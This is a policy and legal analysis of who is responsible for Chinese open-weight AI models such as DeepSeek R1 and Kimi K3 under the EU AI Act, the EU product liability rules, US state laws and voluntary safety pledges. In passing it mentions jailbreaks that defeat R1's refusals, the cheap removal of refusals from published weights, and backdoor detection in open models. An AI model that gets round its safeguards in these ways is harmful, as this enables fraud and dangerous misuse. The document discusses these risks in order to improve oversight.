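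A stricter test might discourage useful retraining, but the Commission has reduced that risk by requiring modifiers to document only their own changes and new data, not the original training. Because these duties are light, the Commission could probably lower the threshold for ordinary models without discouraging much retraining.

Some companies may already cross the existing threshold. Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor's maker, Anysphere, used about three times the original compute, which is nine times the threshold. Some of that may not count. For models that pose no systemic risk, the Commission includes only the compute that directly updates the weights, and reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute to generate practice answers. Anysphere still has a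 much weaker claim than Microsoft to be only a modifier.

### When a Chinese model poses systemic risk

Article 51 of the Act, reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training R1's base model took 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a third of that threshold. DeepSeek says its later reinforcement learning took roughly 5 percent as many chip-hours as training the base, which is too little to bring the total up to the threshold.

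The Commission's general method counts the operations a model performs, and R1 does not use most of its 671 billion weights at each step. Putting all of them into the formula would therefore overstate the count, giving 6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the limit.

The same calculation gives similar results for two other Chinese models from 2025, using figures that their labs have published.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training text | Estimated compute |
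|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1 (base model) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3 235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

Newer models are larger. If Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, uses the same share of them per token as Kimi K2 did, it would pass the 10²⁵ threshold after training on about 19 trillion tokens. That is about a fifth more text than K2 was trained on and much less than Qwen3 was. K3 is therefore probably above the threshold for the presumption, although it could be below if it uses a smaller share of its weights per token.

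A lab whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model doesn't match the capabilities of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as those models improve, but it can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards. It also loses all the open-source exemptions.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. One of the criteria, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces them, is a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. DeepSeek couldn't supply that number for an open-weight model, because Microsoft, Amazon and the other hosts have the customer lists.

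The duty to report serious incidents has the same weakness. If someone uses K3 on an American cloud for a serious cyberattack, Moonshot must report what it knows, but the logs belong to the cloud. Moonshot could require large hosts to report incidents to it in the separate agreements it signs with them, but a lab that uses the MIT licence has no such agreements.

### What the Commission can enforce, and when

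The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026. The legal provider of a model put on the market before August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

R1 came out in January 2025, so DeepSeek has until 2027 to bring it into compliance. Some newer DeepSeek models may also get the extra time, because the Commission treats everything a lab builds from one large training run as the same model. V3.1 appeared in August 2025, after the rules began to apply, but DeepSeek developed it from the V3 base and could argue that the 2027 deadline covers it. DeepSeek couldn't make that argument for V4 if it trained V4 from scratch.

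The Commission can demand information, test a model, order the legal provider to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to withdraw R1 could make DeepSeek take down the weights. It would not by itself require Microsoft and Amazon to delete their copies, because the Commission's powers under the model rules apply to the legal provider.

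It has had the power to fine for less than four months. The best-known European actions against DeepSeek are older and rest on data protection law. Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content that June. Both actions concerned personal data sent to DeepSeek, so they have little bearing on R1 when it runs on an American cloud.

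Much of this allocation is also open to challenge, because the one-third test, the rule for labs that exclude Europe and most of the detail on licences come from the guidelines, which are not binding. The definition of a legal provider, the open-source exemptions and the 10²⁵ presumption are in the Act itself. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It could decide, for instance, that Microsoft did "develop" MAI-DS-R1 within the meaning of Article 3, regardless of how much compute it used. Until the Court rules, companies can expect the Commission to follow its own reading.

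### Who pays when someone is hurt

The AI Act deals with duties to regulators. Other laws cover compensation, including the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law, so some details will vary.

Under the directive, software, including AI systems, is a product whether a customer installs it or uses it through a cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but not that the company was careless. A manufacturer can't exclude this liability in a contract or licence, so the MIT licence's disclaimer wouldn't bind an injured hotel guest.

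The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a compressed copy of R1 would normally be exempt. DeepSeek is a harder case because it also sells access to the same model, and a court could see the free release as part of that business. It is also unclear whether weights alone count as software, since the directive excludes mere information.

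Despite the exclusion, a manufacturer that puts free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. Suppose the hotel chatbot tells a guest with a nut allergy that a dish is safe, and she ends up in hospital. She could try to sue the hotel chain as the chatbot's manufacturer. She might also sue the host as a component manufacturer, if a court regards the hosted model as a defective component. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also be liable as a manufacturer, and this test has no one-third rule.

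If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the guest can also seek compensation from the importer of the product or component. "Importer" here covers products in general, so a host's European arm might qualify even though the AI Act's narrower definition excludes models.

The chain and the host would have defences. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper wasn't liable under the old directive for printing dangerous health advice, because the advice wasn't part of the product. Lawyers for a chatbot's maker will presumably argue the same about a bad answer. That argument seems weaker for a chatbot, because its whole function is to produce answers, but a court might disagree.

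The directive gives the fraud victim much less protection. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so a guest who typed her card number into a fake payment page would have to rely on national law or her bank. The hotel chain can't claim under the directive at all, because only individuals can.

### California, New York and Illinois

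American state laws on the most powerful models focus on whoever trained the model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A host that did no training falls outside that definition, however much it earns from the model.

R1 also falls outside SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times the estimate for R1. So the law doesn't require DeepSeek or Amazon to publish a safety framework or report incidents for R1.

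The law is less clear for a company that retrains a much larger model. SB 53 counts compute from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a Chinese lab published weights that took 10²⁶ operations to train, a company might become a frontier developer with only a little fine-tuning. But a court could read the law as counting only the developer's own training. Counting the original run as well would make California far tougher than the EU on companies that modify models.

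New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 applied to a company that "has trained at least one frontier model" and had spent over $100 million on computing for such training, so a host that only serves a finished model wasn't a developer. Amendments in 2026 brought the law closer to California's, which gives little reason to expect a different answer now. Whether such a host is a developer under Illinois' SB 315 depends on whether the term covers only companies that train a model or also those that offer it to others.

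A less prominent California law, AB 2013, does apply to companies that retrain models. It took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. It defines developers to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use. Fine-tuning can count, and there is no one-third threshold to meet.

California's AB 2013 may explain the training-data summary that Microsoft added to MAI-DS-R1's page. The summary (Microsoft, 2025) is dated 10 December, three weeks before the law took effect, and lists Microsoft as the "Model Developer". It doesn't mention any law, but its questions closely follow AB 2013's list. They cover whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, whether they contain information about consumer groups, and when Microsoft first used them. The summary is therefore only weak evidence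 that Microsoft regards itself as the model's legal provider in Europe.

The summary is not very informative. Microsoft writes that "Text data is not part of the training data", then lists the 460,000 examples, which are text, under "Other". Microsoft says only that it follows the relevant laws when it comes to personal data and copyright.

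## What becomes of the safety pledges

The law requires little of a host that serves a Chinese model unchanged, but many of the companies involved have made voluntary safety pledges. Microsoft and Amazon signed an international set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a Chinese set that December. Both sets are easiest to keep for a company that runs the model it trains. DeepSeek trained the model behind the hotel chain's chatbot but doesn't run it.

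### Who signed what

Companies that sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) make six promises, including to put someone in charge of AI safety, have red teams attack their models before each release or update, protect their data and infrastructure, and tell the public about their models' limits and risks. The alliance works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) argues that this backing gives the pledges particular weight. He notes that the alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations later became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

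The Seoul pledges, set out in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), concentrate on severe risks. Each company promises to publish a safety framework that defines the level at which these risks would be intolerable and explains how it will stay below that level. It also promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it can't do so.

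The Chinese pledges have no such red lines, but they include a promise that the Seoul text lacks, to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". They don't define "appropriate". DeepSeek could say it met this promise by training R1 to refuse some requests and later advising deployers to add a filter. A critic could reply that refusals which fail against most jailbreaks aren't appropriate for a model anyone can download.

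| Releasing lab | Chinese pledges (December 2024) | Seoul pledges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba | Signed | Not signed |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Signed | Signed, May 2024 |
| MiniMax | Signed | Signed, February 2025 |
| Moonshot | Not signed | Not signed |

The table covers the first 17 companies to sign the Chinese pledges, and the Seoul list as it stood after MiniMax joined (MLex, 2025). The English version of the Chinese list uses company names that few customers would recognise, such as "DeepQuest" for DeepSeek and "Shanghai Xiyu Technology" for MiniMax. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, is on neither list, though it may have signed something since.

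In July 2025 CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions, published a revised text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds a seventh promise, on international cooperation, and a new one to assess and prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". It drops an earlier promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and leaves the line on open source unchanged.

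*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. A reader disputes the significance of this in a comment under the article, saying that the new text was a plan for future work that companies hadn't yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just reported on how they were carrying out the first version. If so, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence about its intentions.

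Elmgren et al. wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledges had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2025 edition) lists twelve companies with published frameworks, including Microsoft and Amazon but no Chinese company.

### What publication does to each pledge

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, it can no longer do some of what companies promise in these texts. The table groups the main promises and adds misuse monitoring, which both texts cover only loosely.

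| Pledge | Can the lab meet it before publication? | Does it need control of the running model? | Could a host do it instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes | No | Partly; it can test its own copy before selling access, but the weights are already public |
| Transparency about limits and risks | Yes | No | Partly; it can publish its own tests but can't describe the training |
| Security of the weights | Only until publication | No, but it needs control of every copy | No; anyone can download another copy |
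| Monitoring of misuse | No | Yes | Yes, for its own customers |
| Incident response | Partly; it can prepare a procedure and a contact point | Yes, to stop an incident in progress | Yes, on its own service |
| Later mitigation | No; it can only publish a better version later | Yes | Yes, on its own copy |
| Holding back a model that is too dangerous | Yes, and only then | No | Partly; it can refuse to sell the model |

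The lab is in the best position to test the model before release. A company that keeps its weights private can test the finished service, filters included, but a lab that publishes them should also test what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals. Removing them can be cheap, as the House committees' $4,400 example shows. In Seoul, companies promised to consider "foreseeable use and misuse", which surely includes removing refusals. Under the Chinese pledges, labs are supposed to concentrate on reasoning and on performance in fields such as education, healthcare and finance, and they could do all of that without ever testing a copy of the model with its refusals removed.

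Zhipu's record on transparency looks poor. It signed both sets of pledges but published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, as CAISI noted. It might answer that the Seoul pledges apply only to "frontier" models, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments define as matching or exceeding the most advanced ones. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American leaders, so a Chinese lab in that position could make the same argument. That defence would exempt many of the open-weight models that Western companies use, but it wouldn't help Zhipu with the Chinese pledges, which have no such limit.

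The promise to secure weights mostly stops applying once a lab publishes them. The Seoul text refers to "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so publishing them doesn't break the promise. But companies protect unreleased weights partly because a thief could strip out the safeguards, and publishing the weights lets anyone do the same.

Neither set of pledges expressly commits a company to monitor its customers' requests for signs of abuse. The nearest promise in the Seoul text is to monitor whether safeguards are still adequate. DeepSeek could do some of this for R1 without seeing any traffic, for example by reading published jailbreaks and testing popular modified copies from Hugging Face. It would learn which attacks work, but it would not learn that a fraudster was using one of them on the hotel chain.

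The Chinese promise on incident response concerns infrastructure, meaning the software and hardware that run an AI system. It would require DeepSeek to have a plan for a break-in at its own data centre, but not clearly for someone finding a reliable way to make R1 write phishing messages on Azure.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments also promise to add safeguards when needed to keep risks below their thresholds, and to continue deploying a model only if they expect to stay below them. Zhipu can't stop other companies from running a GLM model once it has published the weights, so it has to judge the risk correctly beforehand. Open-weight labs therefore have good reason to set lower thresholds than closed labs.

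### Whether the hosts' promises cover other labs' models

Microsoft and Amazon promised in Seoul to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly. Azure's DeepSeek service is arguably one of Microsoft's systems, since Microsoft runs and sells it. But both companies then wrote their own, narrower frameworks.

Amazon applies its framework to "frontier models developed by Amazon". It promises not to deploy such a model without adequate safeguards if the model could help a non-expert reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or help a moderately skilled hacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. In a report to the OECD, Amazon says that it uses the framework to classify risks in its own Nova models. If Kimi K3 had one of these abilities, the framework would not stop Amazon from selling access to it on Bedrock,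 though Amazon might refuse for other reasons.

Amazon also says the safeguards for its own frontier models include filters on inputs and outputs, which it calls "a first and last line of defense". A customer using DeepSeek on Bedrock probably doesn't have those filters without creating a guardrail.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) goes a little further, covering both the company's most advanced models and any other lab's model that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission uses the same fraction to decide when a modifier becomes a legal provider. MAI-DS-R1 falls well below that threshold, so neither rule covers it.

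If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute went into the original, it uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is roughly what DeepSeek used to train R1's base model. DeepSeek V4, which Microsoft considered for Copilot Cowork, would therefore almost certainly stay outside the framework too, unless Microsoft retrained it on a very large scale.

Microsoft much more likely meant the framework to cover only models it develops itself. It says in an appendix that the framework "governs first party frontier model development", and the first round of tests begins during a model's initial training, which only the developer can arrange. One sentence could support a broader reading, because Microsoft says there that it runs this first round on "any model" subject to frontier rules under laws such as the EU's AI Act. That could seem to include Kimi K3 if Microsoft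 sold it, since K3 probably exceeds the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

Even a framework that covered DeepSeek's models would do little to stop the fraudster at the hotel, because the framework is meant for disasters, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. Microsoft rates a model as a medium cyber risk if it helps unskilled people with simple phishing, and it allows medium-risk models to go on sale under its ordinary rules.

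The framework also takes open-weight models into account when Microsoft assesses one of its own models, because Microsoft considers how much help the model would give an attacker beyond what is already available, including from open weights. If a Chinese lab had already published a model that is good at writing exploits, a new Microsoft model with the same skill would add less to the danger, and Microsoft could more easily justify releasing it. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of a single release. But if every company reasons this way, the level of risk that counts as normal can rise with each publication, without any company having decided that the new level is acceptable.

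Microsoft still has some oversight of DeepSeek's models on Azure. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a wider internal standard with rules for platforms that run other companies' models. Microsoft has also worked on ways to detect backdoors in open-weight models. It reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, and its red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025. These totals cover all of Microsoft's generative AI work, so they don't show how closely it examined any Chinese model. Microsoft also set this standard itself, whereas it publicly promised, alongside governments, to hold back a dangerous model.

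A host can't supervise another lab's training, so it is reasonable to leave that part out, but it can test the finished weights before offering them for sale. Microsoft already tests its own models thoroughly. To find their limits, it fine-tunes them for the dangerous task, connects them to useful tools and allows for the resources a real attacker would have. Because the weights are open, a host could test DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 the same way without the lab's permission.

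### The case for holding the lab responsible

Before DeepSeek published R1, it could have trained the model longer to refuse harmful requests, offered it only through its own filtered service, or kept it private. After publication, nobody could reverse the decision, and even perfect filtering by Microsoft, Amazon and every inference company would not affect a criminal running his own copy. Only DeepSeek could have kept the weights from him, by not publishing them.

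This argument is most convincing for rare and very large harms. If a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, a single unfiltered copy would be enough to make such harm possible. The lab can also test whether the model helps with weapons before anyone builds anything with it, without knowing who will use it or how.

However, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, the Chinese government can stop companies from releasing weights. He concludes that officials didn't consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The government may therefore share responsibility for those releases, but the labs still chose to publish, and they knew their models better than the officials did.

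A lab could also say that holding back would achieve nothing because a rival would soon publish something similar. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a related argument to Hall about American restrictions. He thinks that once capable models are freely available, limits on American developers are unlikely to keep such models from malicious people elsewhere. He also doubts that a few companies should control the most powerful systems. The lab's argument is fairly strong if its model only matches what is already public, but much weaker if it would be the first to publish a dangerous ability, because even a six-month delay would give banks and hospitals time to repair their systems.

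### The case for hosts and deployers

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues that safety depends on the whole system around a model, and told Hall that the current debate about auditing strengthens that case. DeepSeek's own tests support this view, because its risk-control system stopped most of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks without changing the weights.

Much of the danger also comes from decisions that the cloud and the hotel chain make after DeepSeek releases R1. DeepSeek couldn't have tested the chain's chatbot beforehand, because the chatbot didn't exist yet. The cloud and the chain are also the ones who profit from the arrangement. If DeepSeek were responsible for every product built on R1, it would have to answer for choices it couldn't see or change.

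Ghosh works for Hugging Face, which distributes open weights and so benefits if people look for safety elsewhere in the system. His argument doesn't depend on that interest, but it has two gaps. First, it offers little protection against someone who runs the weights privately for a criminal purpose, because that person controls the whole system and doesn't want to make it safe. Second, "the whole system" isn't a particular person or company, so Microsoft can say that the hotel chain should have tested its chatbot, and the chain can say that it paid Microsoft for a managed service.

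The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they apply to different harms. The lab's decision to publish matters most when the weights alone are enough to cause the harm. When the harm comes through a service that someone sells, the seller and the deployer have far more control over it than the lab.

The developer's and the host's responsibilities overlap where everyone knew about a weakness, as with R1's vulnerability to jailbreaks after DeepSeek published its results. Holding the host more responsible does not make DeepSeek less so. DeepSeek should answer for publishing a model with weak refusals, and the host for selling access to it without protection.

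### Whether labs and hosts can warn each other

The lab and the host could divide the work more easily if they shared what they knew, as Amazon and Anthropic do. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* describes how AWS's red team worked with Anthropic to improve the protections on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has also committed to response times for reported problems. If someone finds a way around the protections, Amazon knows whom to tell and roughly how long a response should take.

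The MIT licence creates no such channel between Amazon and DeepSeek, though the two could have a private arrangement. Moonshot's separate agreements with large hosts would be a natural place for such an arrangement, but Moonshot's public licence doesn't mention safety reports.

Microsoft and Amazon already have ways to apply a lab's rules to cloud customers. Microsoft gives xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the right to enforce its own use policy against customers who use its Grok models on Azure. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes an Amazon clause that requires Bedrock customers to follow the use policy of the model's maker. A Chinese lab could use that clause to ban fraud, for example, but the ban would add little because Amazon's own rules already forbid intentional deception. The lab would help the host more by warning it about a new jailbreak than by adding another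 prohibition.

The Seoul pledges come closest to a shared promise. Zhipu, Microsoft and Amazon all pledged to "work toward information sharing" and to encourage outsiders to report problems. The pledges don't specify with whom they should share information, or when. Amazon says it exchanges threat information with other frontier developers through industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. Those exchanges might not help with a flaw in Zhipu's GLM unless somebody also told Zhipu.

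CnAISDA could conceivably act as a go-between, since it exists mainly to talk to foreigners about AI safety. But according to Elmgren and colleagues, it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own in October 2025. In March 2025, the US added one of CnAISDA's member institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, to its Entity List, which prohibits American organisations from trading with the institute or transferring technology to it. Elmgren and colleagues expect the listing to discourage non-commercial contact too, although it doesn't forbid it.

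A simpler channel wouldn't need an agreement between the companies. DeepSeek could publish an address for safety reports and a list of known weaknesses for each version of its weights, as many software makers do for security holes. Microsoft, a small inference company and a firm running its own copy could all read the notices. Attackers could read them too, but a short delay before publishing the details would give hosts time to update their filters.

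### China's draft rules on open models

China may eventually set its own rules. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the country's standards body has begun drafting rules for how companies release and reuse open models, and its planning ministry has linked open-source sharing to compliance systems. Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness with control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

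Chinese rules on release could make the existing pledges more precise. They could define "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects, for instance by requiring a lab to test a copy of its model that doesn't refuse requests and publish the results before the weights go online. Western customers would then also get better-tested weights and more information about them.

Rules on reuse could require anyone who adapts a model to name the original, much like the bill of materials that the House chairmen propose. The Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 with some government funding. Its configuration files revealed that it was based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

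A Chinese standard would have little direct authority over Rakuten or Microsoft, so it would probably have to work through the licences that Chinese labs attach to their models. Those labs could put new conditions on future weights, but they couldn't withdraw the MIT licence from the copies of R1 and V3 that companies already have.

The rules also might not focus on the risks that worry a Western host. Webster notes that Mandarin generally uses the same word for "safety" and "security", and Chinese regulators of AI services pay close attention to political content. A rule for the safe release of open models could therefore require stronger refusals on malware, stricter political censorship, or both. The hotel chain would welcome the stronger refusals, but a host might have to retrain the model to remove the censorship.
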